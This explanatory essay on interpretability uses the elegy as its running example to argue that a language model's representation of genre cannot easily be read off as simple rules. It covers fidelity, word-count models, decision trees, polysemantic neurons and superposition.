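# Why a neural network's representation of genre cannot be read off as simple rules

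## Genre, and how a language model processes a text

A neural network is a program made of a very large number of simple arithmetic steps, and a language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Given a short poem about a death and asked to name the kind of poem, a current model will usually produce the word "elegy". Anyone who has the model's files can inspect every number behind that output and get the same numbers by running the poem through again. But no one can point to the rule that produced the label, and the files contain no line such as "sad vocabulary, therefore elegy". It takes experiments to find out whether a simple rule could stand in for the numbers, meaning a short condition on describable properties of a text that gives the network's output on nearly all texts.

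### What genre is

Genre, in the broad sense, is a kind of text that readers recognise, such as elegy, mystery or news report. The Poetry Foundation describes the traditional English elegy as a lament for someone dead, often melancholy, that ends with some consolation. This description covers the poem's subject and ending but not its form. A program can count the fourteen lines of a sonnet, but an elegy has no such pattern to check, so *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (Walsh, Preus and Antoniak, 2024) classes it as an "unfixed" form. Readers disagree even about fixed forms. When the same researchers asked 15 literary scholars to classify poems from the text alone, 67% recognised the sonnet and 53% the ballad.

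Genre is hard to reduce to simple rules partly because genres have histories. Underwood (2016), in *The Life Cycles of Genres*, treats them as social institutions created by particular traditions of writing and reading, with boundaries that scholars dispute. Some scholars group the Newgate novel, an early nineteenth-century kind of story about criminals, with Agatha Christie's work as crime fiction. Others hold that genres never stop changing, or that each generation replaces the previous generation's genres. In *distant reading and the blurry edges of genre* (2014), Underwood described a statistical model that used word frequencies and had learned from human labels. It had trouble classifying the same books that people find hard to place. He thought this unremarkable because the model had learned the boundary from those labels, but he was surprised by how many books in a library sit on that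 boundary.

Everyday writing and speech also fall into kinds, which linguists often call registers. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register by the situation in which it is used and the language common in that situation. Conversation, for example, has far more "I", "you" and questions than news reporting, because two people are addressing each other, while a reporter has no particular reader to address. Biber and Conrad use "genre" more narrowly, for the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. But Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, found that much of the computational literature uses "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably, and the broad sense of "genre" covers all three.

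### How a model picks up genre

Developers first train a language model on one task, predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. For each passage of training text, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. A large model has billions of weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

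Nobody has to give the network a definition of an elegy. The training text will include glossaries that define the word, but these are more text to predict, not instructions for the program to carry out. The network learns about genre because genre helps it predict text. Biber and Conrad observe that "ok, see ya later" would be an unsurprising end to a conversation and an almost inconceivable end to a textbook. A network that computed the same probabilities in both places would predict badly in at least one of them, so training would push its weights towards telling the two apart. The text that developers collect from the web contains many such differences. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes one large collection in which an automatic classifier sorted the documents into 25 registers under nine main headings. It labelled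 27.1% of the English part as informative description and 6.5% as interactive discussion. People learn many kinds of text in a similar way. Biber and Conrad note that native speakers pick up the conventions of conversation without anyone explaining formal rules to them.

That argument explains why genre should be learnable from prediction. Walsh and colleagues measured how well language models recognize poetic forms. They gave six models the text of a poem and a list of forms to choose from, with no worked examples. They scored the labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and, for elegies, is high only when a model finds most of them and seldom applies the label to other poems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model long since overtaken, scored 0.78 on elegies that its predecessor GPT-4 could continue from memory and 0.75 on elegies that GPT-4 could not. So recall of famous poems probably explains little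 of its success with this form. Two conventional classifiers trained on 100 poems of each common form did poorly, with a score as low as 0.06 for elegies. Commercial models are trained further after the prediction stage, so these scores do not show that prediction alone produced the skill.

### Vectors, directions and dot products

While a trained network processes a text, it computes a second kind of number, the activation. Unlike weights, which are the same for every text, activations depend on the input, and changing a single word will change many of them. The network handles activations in vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers.

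A vector of two numbers is easy to picture, as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of graph paper to a point on it. Suppose that a tiny network turns one poem into the vector (3, 1) and another into (1, −2). A direction is a way that an arrow can point, say that of (0.6, 0.8), which runs up and to the right and has a length of one. To find out how far a poem's vector extends in that direction, multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. This is the dot product:

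- for the first poem, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6
- for the second poem, 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1.0

A linear classifier compares a dot product with a cut-off. If the rule is "elegy when the result is above 1", only the first of the two poems gets the label. On the graph paper, the cut-off is a straight line with the elegies on one side. A third poem at (−1, 4) also has a dot product of 2.6, although its arrow points in quite a different direction from the first poem's. The classifier cannot distinguish these two poems because it measures only their position along one direction.

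In a real model the vectors have thousands of numbers and no one can draw them, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers call a direction that stands for some property an internal feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is a useful approximation, with known exceptions, that models store concepts as directions. The directions also don't correspond one-to-one with the numbers in a vector, because a network can hold more directions than its vectors have numbers by letting them overlap slightly.

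### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer might split the sentence "We buried her in May." into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. It then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table of weights. At this stage the vector for "May" is the same whether the word is a month, a name or the start of a polite request.

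The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer performs two steps, and each step computes a new vector for every position and adds it to the one already there. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer does this:

vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, the network computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the vector at "May", it takes the dot product of the query at "May" with the key at "May" and at every earlier position. The softmax function turns the results into positive shares that add up to one, and the network mixes the values in those proportions. If "in" receives a large share, the vector at "May" can take on something that marks the word as a month. Similarly,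 a large share for "buried" could help the vector at "her" to mark a dead person, whereas "We buried it" might suggest a time capsule. A layer runs many such calculations side by side, each with its own weights. These links are illustrations, and it takes experiments to find out which ones a given model forms.

The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It takes the dot product of the position's vector with many directions and adds a constant to each result. It then applies a function that, in the simplest version, replaces negative numbers with zero, and uses a second set of weights to turn the results into a vector of the original length. Replacing negative numbers with zero lets the step detect combinations of features. Suppose one measurement is 1 when the text concerns a death and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the text is verse and 0 otherwise. Adding them and subtracting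 1.5 gives 0.5 when both hold and a negative number otherwise, so only verse about a death produces a nonzero result after the zeroing. A weighted sum alone cannot do this, because a mention of death would add the same amount in a poem as in a police report.

Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. Each layer adds two vectors to the stream, so the final vector at any position is the starting vector plus 64 others.

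After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of that token's own weight vector with the final residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how softmax then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Only the scores at the last position count, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no other position has access to the whole text.

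A language model predicts a genre label in the same way as any other next token. If the words "This line comes from an" follow the sentence about May, the network gives output scores to "elegy", "obituary" and "essay". If "elegy" scores two points higher than "obituary", softmax makes it about 7.4 times as probable. Everything the network has computed about the line's genre affects the label only through such differences in score.

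### Why full access is not an explanation

In a model of Gaperon's size, the six tokens of the sentence about May produce 786,432 numbers in the residual stream, counting one vector per token after each layer and ignoring the values computed within layers. A researcher can print all of these numbers, along with every multiplication that led to the score for "elegy". The printout would be a correct and complete account of how the model produced the label, but it would be useless to a reader and would cover only that sentence. If the researcher changed "her" to "it", they would have to run the network again to learn the new score.

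Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a good explanation is much shorter than the facts it covers and lets a person predict facts not yet seen. They point out that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is smaller than the original document but no easier to understand. They also distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. A rule about sad words could give the same labels as a model on a thousand poems and still misdescribe how the model arrived at them.

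Some skills can be reduced to a few simple rules. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Nobody has found comparable rules for the board game Go, and the networks that play it well store what they have learned in their weights. Lillicrap and Kording argue that most skills that depend on detailed knowledge of the world are like Go, because the world is full of particulars that follow from no general principle. People can write the code that trains such a network in a few pages and understand every line, but the trained weights remain opaque to them.

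*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful. It grants that some networks may have no satisfying description, but holds that it is reasonable to expect something shorter than a list of all weights and activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and conjecture that people can understand whatever a network has learned that carries over to new cases. Genre is only a small part of what a language model can do, so it might have a short description even if the whole model has none. But telling an elegy from a parody of one takes a good deal of knowledge about words, death and literary conventions, and Lillicrap and Kording expect that sort of knowledge to resist compression.

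Researchers have four main ways of looking for such a description. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to see whether they predict the genre. In an intervention, researchers change some activations and check whether the output changes. Word scores give each input word a number for its share in one output. Circuit tracing follows a single prompt through the network, from the input words to the internal features they activate and on to the output score. Barez and colleagues stress that evidence of correlation is weaker than evidence of cause.

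## What would count as a simple rule for genre

A simple rule for genre must be brief enough for a person to state, refer only to cues, and agree with the network on nearly all texts. "Elegies are sad poems" is brief, but nobody could use it to reproduce the network's labels, and a full list of the network's weights is far too long to apply by hand.

### Cues and fidelity

A cue is a property of the input that a person can describe, such as sad vocabulary, metre or first-person narration. The rule "elegy if the poem contains at least three words from this list of forty" refers only to a cue. "Elegy if activation 2,113 in layer 20 is above 0.7" is just as short and might be more exact, but a reader could not apply it from the poem alone. A reader must also be able to check a cue without first deciding the genre. "Elegy if the poem sincerely mourns someone" fails this test, despite being short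 and seemingly accurate, because a reader who can tell sincere mourning from mockery can already mostly tell an elegy from a parody.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a rule agrees with the network it describes. It differs from accuracy, which is agreement with human labels. For example, in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's language model Llama 3 8B to sort passages of fiction into five genres, and it matched librarians' labels on 74.1% of them. A rule that always matched the librarians would have perfect accuracy but only 74.1% fidelity to this network.

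A high percentage can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In *Literary Time Travel* (2024), Bjerring-Hansen, Al-Laith and colleagues studied 859 Danish and Norwegian novels from the last 30 years of the nineteenth century, which literary scholars had labelled as historical or contemporary in setting. Only 17% of the 130 latest novels were historical, so a rule that labelled every one "contemporary" would be right 83% of the time. There is no agreed cut-off for how short or faithful a rule must be. A reasonable standard is that a person can remember the rule while reading and that it gives the same label as the network on at least 95% of texts, in a sample where each genre is well represented.

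### Three versions of the claim

In its strongest form, the claim that nobody can read a network's representation of genre as simple rules means that no simple rule exists, because every short condition on cues disagrees with the network too often. A single rule that passed all the tests would refute this. Proving it is much harder, because other rules remain untested even if every rule tried so far has failed. A program could check every rule that uses three yes-or-no cues from a fixed list of 20. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three cues and 256 ways to assign two labels to their eight combinations, which gives 291,840 rules to compare with the network's labels. If they all failed, that would show only that no three of those 20 cues were enough.

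A more cautious version of the claim is that a simple rule exists but is not visible in the weights. Suppose a network labeled nearly all fourteen-line poems "sonnet" and almost nothing else. The rule would be simple, but probably no weight would contain the number fourteen, and people would find the rule by counting lines in the poems. Someone could refute this version by working out the correct rule from the weights before running the network on any text, or by showing that no such rule exists.

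The most modest version of the claim is that, whatever the network has learned, current tools return percentages, scores or diagrams instead of a rule. A method that took an ordinary language model and returned a short, faithful rule about cues would refute this version. The boldest version implies the modest one, because no method can return a simple rule if none exists. The modest version does not imply the boldest, because better tools might find rules that current tools miss. The answer may also differ from genre to genre.

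### Sad vocabulary and the elegy

The rule "sad vocabulary means elegy" is brief and refers to a cue. It gives the wrong label for all of these texts:

| Text | Sad words | Label from the rule | Label from most readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Goldsmith's "An Elegy on the Death of a Mad Dog" | yes | elegy | mock elegy |
| An obituary | yes | elegy | obituary |
| A clinical article on grief | yes | elegy | medical writing |
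| A blues lyric about a lost lover | yes | elegy | blues |
| W. S. Merwin's "Elegy" | no | not an elegy | elegy |

We can try to fix each mistake by adding a requirement to the rule. Requiring verse excludes the obituary and the clinical article. Requiring a death excludes most blues lyrics, but not "St. James Infirmary", in which the singer finds his sweetheart dead in hospital.

Goldsmith's poem of 1766 is harder to exclude. A dog bites a man and the neighbours expect the man to die, but in the last line the dog dies instead. The poem is in verse, includes a death and uses the word "sad" to describe the wound. A rule that excluded poems in its bouncing metre, which seems to signal the joke, would also exclude Wordsworth's "She dwelt among the untrodden ways". That poem mourns a young woman called Lucy in the same stanza, with alternating lines of eight and six syllables and alternating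 rhymes. Readers take one poem as comic and the other as grave because of what happens in them and how the poets tell it. The rule could exclude comic poems, but then someone would have to judge whether a poem is comic, which is close to the judgement the rule was meant to replace.

No rule about vocabulary can identify the genre of Merwin's poem. The poem is one line of six words, in which the speaker wonders whom they would show "it" to. None of the words is sad. A reader has to work out that "it" is probably the poem itself, and that the person who should have seen it is dead.

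These cases test the rule against readers' labels, but a network could share some of the rule's mistakes. If a model labelled Goldsmith's poem a sincere elegy, the rule would correctly predict the model's label even though it misclassified the poem. Rare cases would also barely lower the rule's fidelity on an ordinary collection of poems. On a large sample of web pages, the rule would probably do badly, because obituaries and news reports of deaths are far more common there than elegies.

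### Family resemblance and change over time

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a general reason to doubt definitions of this sort. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he looked for a feature common to all games and found none. Board games, card games and ball games have many overlapping similarities, as members of a family do in build, eye colour and gait, and he called this family resemblance. Bjerring-Hansen and colleagues note that contemporary literary scholars take a similar view of genre, that it has many features but no single defining one.

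Family resemblance does not rule out a simple rule, however. A genre might have five typical cues and five texts that each lack a different one. No cue is present in all five texts, but the rule "at least four of the five cues" picks out every text and is easy to remember. Wittgenstein's argument is therefore much less of a problem for rules that count cues than for rules that require a common feature.

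Everyday registers raise a different difficulty, because their linguistic features are evidence of the register and do not define it. Argamon, following Biber and Conrad, defines a register first by its situation of use. He also describes research, begun by Biber, that places texts on continuous scales, such as the one from narrative to non-narrative. Any cut-off on such a scale will separate some texts that are almost alike. But the same research gives simple rules some support, since many linguistic features rise and fall together along each scale, and a handful of them might be enough to place a text.

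Genres might also change too quickly for any one rule to last. In *The Life Cycles of Genres*, Underwood tested this idea by gathering groups of texts that particular readers had put together and then modelling how similar the texts in those groups were. A later version of the study became a chapter of his book *Distant Horizons*, and *Volume Metadata from Underwood, Distant Horizons, Chap. 2* lists the works he used. They include:

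- 89 works from 1829 to 1941 that the Lilly Library in Indiana listed under the heading "The First Hundred Years of Detective Fiction"
- 146 works from 1923 to 1989 that librarians had categorised as detective or mystery fiction
- 96 works from 1764 to 1988 in a published chronology of the Gothic
- 144 works from 1901 to 1989 that librarians had tagged as science fiction
- seven Newgate novels and 14 Victorian sensation novels

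For contrast, Underwood drew 169 works of fiction at random from one digital library and 202 from another, though he rejected unsuitable volumes from the first batch. He also mixed 224 Gothic, science fiction and crime books into what he called a "ghastly genre stew". If a model could recognise this artificial group as well as it recognised detective fiction, its success with detective fiction would be little evidence that the genre is coherent.

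Post45's book review *Ted Underwood, Distant Horizons* (2019) explains the procedure. As in Underwood's 2014 work, the models learned from word frequencies and human labels. He then applied each model to books from outside its categories to see how closely they resembled the books it had learned from. This makes it possible to compare periods, for example by checking whether a model of nineteenth-century science fiction, trained only against other books of its time, makes similar predictions to a model of the twentieth-century genre.

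Underwood had expected textual patterns to be less stable than the communities of readers who used the labels, or at least treated that as the default view. Trettien, in *Underwood 2019*, a set of reading notes on his book, quotes his conclusion that the patterns were "if anything, more durable". Underwood (2020) trained models on books grouped by people ranging from Edwardian advertisers to present-day librarians, and found science fiction more stable across two centuries than fantasy, even though science fiction had changed its name. Historical change is therefore a weaker objection to simple rules than the scholarly disputes suggest, at least for science fiction. But the stable pattern was spread over a great many word frequencies, so its stability does not show that it can be reduced to a short rule.

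### A toy example of interaction

Rules about single cues fail on mock elegies because of interaction, where the effect of one cue depends on which other cues are present. A very small example shows what this does to a rule. Suppose that a network's score for "elegy" over "parody" is

g = 4s − 8sb

where s is 1 if a poem contains sad words and 0 if it does not, and b is 1 if the metre is jaunty and 0 if it is not. A positive g favours elegy, a negative g favours parody, and zero favours neither. In a poem with a plain metre, adding sad words raises the score by 4. In a poem with a jaunty metre, adding the same words lowers it by 4, because solemn language in a bouncing rhythm suggests a joke.

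Many people would try to summarise the network with an additive rule, which gives each cue a fixed number of points and adds them up. The standard way to find the best one is least squares, which chooses the points that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If the four kinds of poem are equally common, the averages are enough to work it out:

- Poems with sad words score 4 and −4, which average 0. Poems without them score 0 and 0, which also average 0. Sad words therefore get 0 points.
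- Poems with a plain metre score 0 and 4, which average 2. Poems with a jaunty metre score 0 and −4, which average −2. A jaunty metre therefore gets −4 points, from a starting value of 2.

The best additive rule is 2 − 4b, and it compares with the network as follows:

| Sad words (s) | Jaunty metre (b) | Network (g) | Additive rule (2 − 4b) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
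| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

The rule's squared errors add up to 16. The network's scores average zero and their squares add up to 32, so the rule explains half of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ from one another. The rule's fidelity is also one half, because it matches the network's verdict only for the two kinds of poem that contain sad words. Its worst flaw is that it gives sad words no weight. Someone who had only the rule would conclude that sad words don't affect the network's score, but the score is zero for every poem without them. Methods that give each word a single score have a similar problem.

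The rule's weight on sad words also depends on the sample. Suppose that half of all poems contain sad words, and that only one poem in ten is jaunty, whether or not it contains them. The best additive rule becomes 0.4 + 3.2s − 4b and explains about 74% of the variance. Sad words now look important, although the network hasn't changed. Two researchers who fit this kind of rule to the same network using different samples could disagree about whether sad words matter, even if all their calculations were correct.

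A rule can be simple even when cues interact. The toy network favours elegy when sad words appear in a plain metre, parody when they appear in a jaunty metre, and neither label when there are no sad words. Rules are harder to keep simple when many cues interact. Twenty yes-or-no cues have 1,048,576 combinations, and if the effect of each cue depended on all the others in no regular way, a complete rule might need a separate entry for each combination. A real network may be more regular than that, so experiments are needed to find out how many interactions matter for genre.

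### Fitting a word-count model

Researchers can look for a rule without examining the inside of the network, for example by fitting a word-count model. Such a model gives every word a weight for each genre, multiplies each weight by how often the word occurs and adds up the results. It ignores word order. Its appeal is that anyone can inspect the weights. Underwood trained a model of this kind to separate novels from biographies, and the result sounds very much like a simple rule. Post45 reports that action verbs, body parts and words for seeing and hearing counted towards fiction, while political terms and abstractions counted towards biography.

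Word-count models classify some kinds of text well, which is strong evidence against the idea that genre is beyond all rules. Underwood found that his models agreed with human labels on broad categories such as fiction and poetry 93 to 94% of the time, about as often as the human labellers agreed with one another. According to Post45, his *Distant Horizons* gives two reasons for trusting word counts. They had predicted readers' judgements as well as more complex methods had, and genre is "expressed redundantly on many different levels", so a text that belongs to a genre by its plot or form will usually show it in its vocabulary too. The literary scholar Nan Z. Da objected that counting words cannot capture the complexity of literature. The models' success is a good answer to her when the aim is to sort ordinary examples.

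It is a weaker answer for texts that imitate a genre to mock it. Scholars usually read Thomas Pynchon's novel *The Crying of Lot 49* as a spoof of detective fiction, but Underwood's model classified it as science fiction. He suggested that the model was responding to Pynchon's fascination with the scale of mass society. That may be right, but it is a critic's interpretation of a sum of word weights, none of which stands for scale or society.

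Bamman and colleagues compared word counts with language models on ten tasks. For genre, they took five passages of about 500 words from each of 150 books in each of five genres: science fiction, detective stories, adventure stories, love stories and westerns. They kept each author's books in a single part of the data, so that no model could succeed by recognising an author it had trained on. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The results on the test passages were:

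| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | training on labelled passages | 52.8% |
| BERT, an early language model | training on labelled passages | 61.4% |
| RoBERTa, a successor to BERT | training on labelled passages | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | training on labelled passages | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | a prompt with ten examples | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | a prompt with ten examples | 72.4% |

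These figures limit how well the word-count model could describe Llama 3 8B. Llama labeled about 266 more of the 1,250 test passages correctly than the word-count model did. The two must have disagreed on at least that many passages, so the word-count model's fidelity to Llama was at most 78.7%, well short of agreement on nearly all texts. Training a word-count model to match Llama's labels instead of the librarians' might raise that figure.

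On other tasks, word counts did as well as the language models, or nearly as well. The word-count model was right on 87.5% of passages when identifying stream-of-consciousness writing, compared with 92.5% for GPT-4o. It also scored 87.5% at separating narrative from non-narrative passages, compared with 83.0% for GPT-4o. Earlier research described by Bamman and colleagues found that the strongest cue for stream of consciousness was a very simple one, the number of different words in a passage relative to its length.

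Developers have since replaced all the language models in this comparison with far stronger ones, so these scores don't show the most a model can do with genre. The word-count score is less likely to go out of date, because the same method trained on the same passages would give about the same result today. If newer models are more accurate on these passages, the gap between language models and the word-count method has grown.

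A simple rule can sometimes identify a genre even when word counts can't, because it can use other features such as layout. On a test of telling haiku from other poems, the word-count model scored 70.5%, BERT 78.2% and RoBERTa 98.6%. BERT and RoBERTa are similar networks, but the standard software that prepares text for BERT discards line breaks, while RoBERTa's keeps them. If the poems in the test still had their line breaks, layout may account for much of the gap between the two networks. A rule about the number and length of lines might then match RoBERTa better than any list of words.

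Historical novels come closer still to a simple rule. The scholars who labelled the Scandinavian novels first checked the title and subtitle, which often named a dead monarch or included the phrase "historical novel", and then looked for a date in the opening pages. Publishers had good reason to advertise the setting, since readers were buying the novels for it. When Bjerring-Hansen and colleagues trained language models on titles and subtitles alone, the best reached an F1 score of 0.91 on the 130 latest novels, against about 0.70 for guessing in proportion to the labels. The best score using the first 15 sentences instead was 0.86. A short list of title words could therefore plausibly match these networks on most novels, but the scores measure the networks' agreement with scholars, so they do not give the fidelity of such a list to the networks. Exceptions are also easy to find. *Ridder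 Thorvald* (*Knight Thorvald*) sounds medieval but opens in a modern city café.

The main objection to treating successful word-count models as simple rules is that most of them are not short. Bamman and colleagues trained one with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and five genres, so it could have up to 500,000 weights, one for each word in each genre. To apply it to a passage by hand, a person would have to look up a few hundred words, multiply and add for each genre, and compare five totals. They could follow every step and get the label, but they would not have learned a rule they could use on the next passage.

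People who work with such models usually summarize them by listing the words with the largest weights. This works best when a genre has its own vocabulary. Textual Optics Lab's *Machine Learning for Genre Classification (2/2)* contrasts fantasy, which has clear markers such as wizards and elves, with domestic fiction, which covers any novel centred on family or home life. The top words for domestic fiction included "wedding", "grandchild" and "birthday", but also "italy" and "socialism". A rule that kept only the sensible words would be a different classifier, so its fidelity would have to be measured again. Underwood was cautious about his own summaries for a similar reason. In a passage Trettien quotes, he allows that categories such as "body parts" may be useful as "loose abbreviations" but says we cannot trust them to describe cultural phenomena precisely.

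### Training a decision tree to imitate the network

A second way, called rule extraction, is to fit a rule to the network's own labels. The rule is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a label. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many texts and records each text's cues and the label the network gives it. Examples are plentiful because the network supplies the labels. An algorithm finds the cue that best separates the labels, divides the texts by that cue, and repeats the process within each group until the tree reaches a chosen size. The researcher then measures the tree's fidelity on new texts.

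A tree with two questions can represent the toy function g. The first question is whether the poem contains sad words. If it does not, the tree favours neither label. If it does, the second question is whether the metre is jaunty. A jaunty metre gives parody, and any other metre gives elegy. This tree has three endings and a fidelity of 100%, compared with 50% for the best additive rule. Trees can represent interactions because the second question comes up only after a particular answer to the first.

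A decision tree that closely matches a real network has to be large. Suppose 100 poems contain sad words and ten of them are jaunty. A tree with no questions, which labels every poem "elegy", matches the toy network on 90 of them, and adding one question about metre brings that to 100. In a real network, the remaining mismatches would involve many rarer combinations of cues, and each further question would probably correct fewer texts than the one before. A tree that allows ten questions in a row can have 1,024 endings. The researcher therefore has to choose between a small tree that often fails to match the network and an accurate one that is too large to remember.

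Some short rules need very large decision trees, so a large tree does not prove that no simple rule exists. The family-resemblance rule "at least four of the five cues" needs a tree with 15 endings. "At least 11 of these 21 cues" is just as easy to state, but its tree needs 705,432 endings because there are so many ways to reach 11 cues.

The tree is also limited to the cues that someone has thought to measure. If those cues leave out what distinguishes Goldsmith's poem from Wordsworth's, no tree built from them will separate the two for the right reason. Researchers could make the tree short and perhaps faithful by having a second language model judge whether each poem is comic, but one of the tree's questions would then depend on another network whose own rule nobody knows.

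If a small tree passed all the tests, it would show that a simple rule exists for that network and genre, but not that the network itself uses the questions in the tree.

### Asking the model for its rule

The easiest method is to ask the model how it recognises an elegy. A current model will readily give a short answer in terms a person understands. However, the answer may not be faithful, because the model can produce a textbook definition of elegy whether or not its own labels follow that definition.

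In a related experiment, Bamman and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from each category, labelled with numbers instead of genre names, and asked it to list the characteristics that separated the categories. This tests whether a model can find a rule in labelled examples, which is a different task from reporting how it assigns labels itself. For detective stories, the list was sensible and included investigators, clues and evidence. For westerns, it listed personal experiences, reflection and first-person narration. For science fiction, it listed frequent dialogue, physical action, detailed description and suspense, with no mention of science, machines or the future.

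The researchers warn against taking such lists at face value. In a task about characters' emotions, GPT-4o gave particular names, such as Dora, as signs of joy, but the link was a coincidence in the examples. The gap between sorting texts and describing how they differ was wider for folktales. GPT-4o assigned 83.8% of tales to the right one of 70 types when it had descriptions of the types, but the characteristics it produced from labelled tales did not usefully distinguish the types.

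Asking the model to write out its reasoning before giving a label did not help much either. On passages set aside for development, with ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the five fiction genres was 68.2% with written reasoning and 72.9% without it. The researchers found no meaningful difference across the tasks. This is only weak evidence about rules, since a model might follow a rule without becoming more accurate by writing it down.

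A direct test would be to give the rule to people who have not seen the model's labels, ask them to apply it to new texts, and count how often their labels match the model's. The list for science fiction would probably do poorly, because most adventure stories also have dialogue, action and suspense.

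## How one network stores many features in the same neurons

A neural network would be easy to read if it had one neuron for each genre. A neuron is a unit of the feed-forward step that measures the incoming vector along one direction. If one neuron had a positive activation for elegies and zero for everything else, a researcher could study its incoming weights to find out what activates it. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this arrangement, with one computing element for each thing represented, a local representation, and noted that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of its knowledge.

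The alternative is a distributed representation, which lecture slides from the University of Toronto define as a many-to-many relationship in which many neurons take part in representing each concept and each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. A genre could have a distributed representation even if some neurons were easy to interpret. For example, if one neuron responded to verse, another to death and a third to praise of a person, the three together would be strong evidence of an elegy, though none of them alone would represent elegy.

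### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Most neurons in language models are hard to interpret. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. A stronger model might write better explanations, but people who inspect neurons by hand also struggle to interpret them. In one small language model, researchers found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns for each neuron they examined.

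Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The essay gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both poetry and dice. If a neuron in a language model responded to elegies, tide tables and Portuguese, a high activation would not show which of the three was present. A researcher would have to look at other neurons to find out, and those are probably polysemantic too.

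The polysemanticity observed in neurons can have several causes. A neuron may compute a useful combination of two properties. For example, a network can multiply x and y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A neuron that measures x + y will respond when either number is large, so it appears to have two meanings even though it computes only their sum. A neuron might also track a single property that the researcher has no name for.

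### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons combines two ideas. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store properties as directions. On this view, the network's vector for a text is the sum of the directions for the text's properties, each multiplied by the strength of that property. The second is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its vector has numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this under some conditions.

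Three features in a vector of two numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose that a network has to record whether a text concerns a death, whether it is verse and whether it is funny. It can use three directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

- death: (1, 0)
- verse: (−0.5, 0.87)
- humour: (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the text's vector with that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. The table gives the results before and after this threshold.

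| Properties of the text | Vector | Dot products (death, verse, humour) | Readings after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| death | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| death and verse | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| death, verse and humour | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the threshold removes the interference and the reading is perfect. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. A comic poem about a death, such as Goldsmith's elegy for the mad dog, has all three properties. Their directions cancel out, so the network represents the poem the same way as a text that has none of them.

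Each number in the vector is hard to interpret on its own. The first is −0.5 both for a text that is only verse and for one that is only funny, so it does not distinguish them. The second is zero both for a text about a death and for a text with no properties at all. A person could read most of these vectors by knowing the three directions, but not by looking at one number at a time.

This way of storing features works well only if they rarely occur together. If each property occurs independently in one text in 100, a text that has one will have another only about 2% of the time. If each occurs in half of all texts, that figure is 75%. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained to store five features in two numbers. The networks stored only the two most important features when features were common, but all five when they were rare, with their directions pointing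 to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without a threshold never gained from storing extra features.

Larger vectors have room for far more features. Vectors with 4,096 entries can point in at most 4,096 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of entries. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons even if the network has to read each feature with a simple weighted sum. A current model therefore has ample room to store features for elegy, mock elegy and many other kinds of text without a neuron for each.

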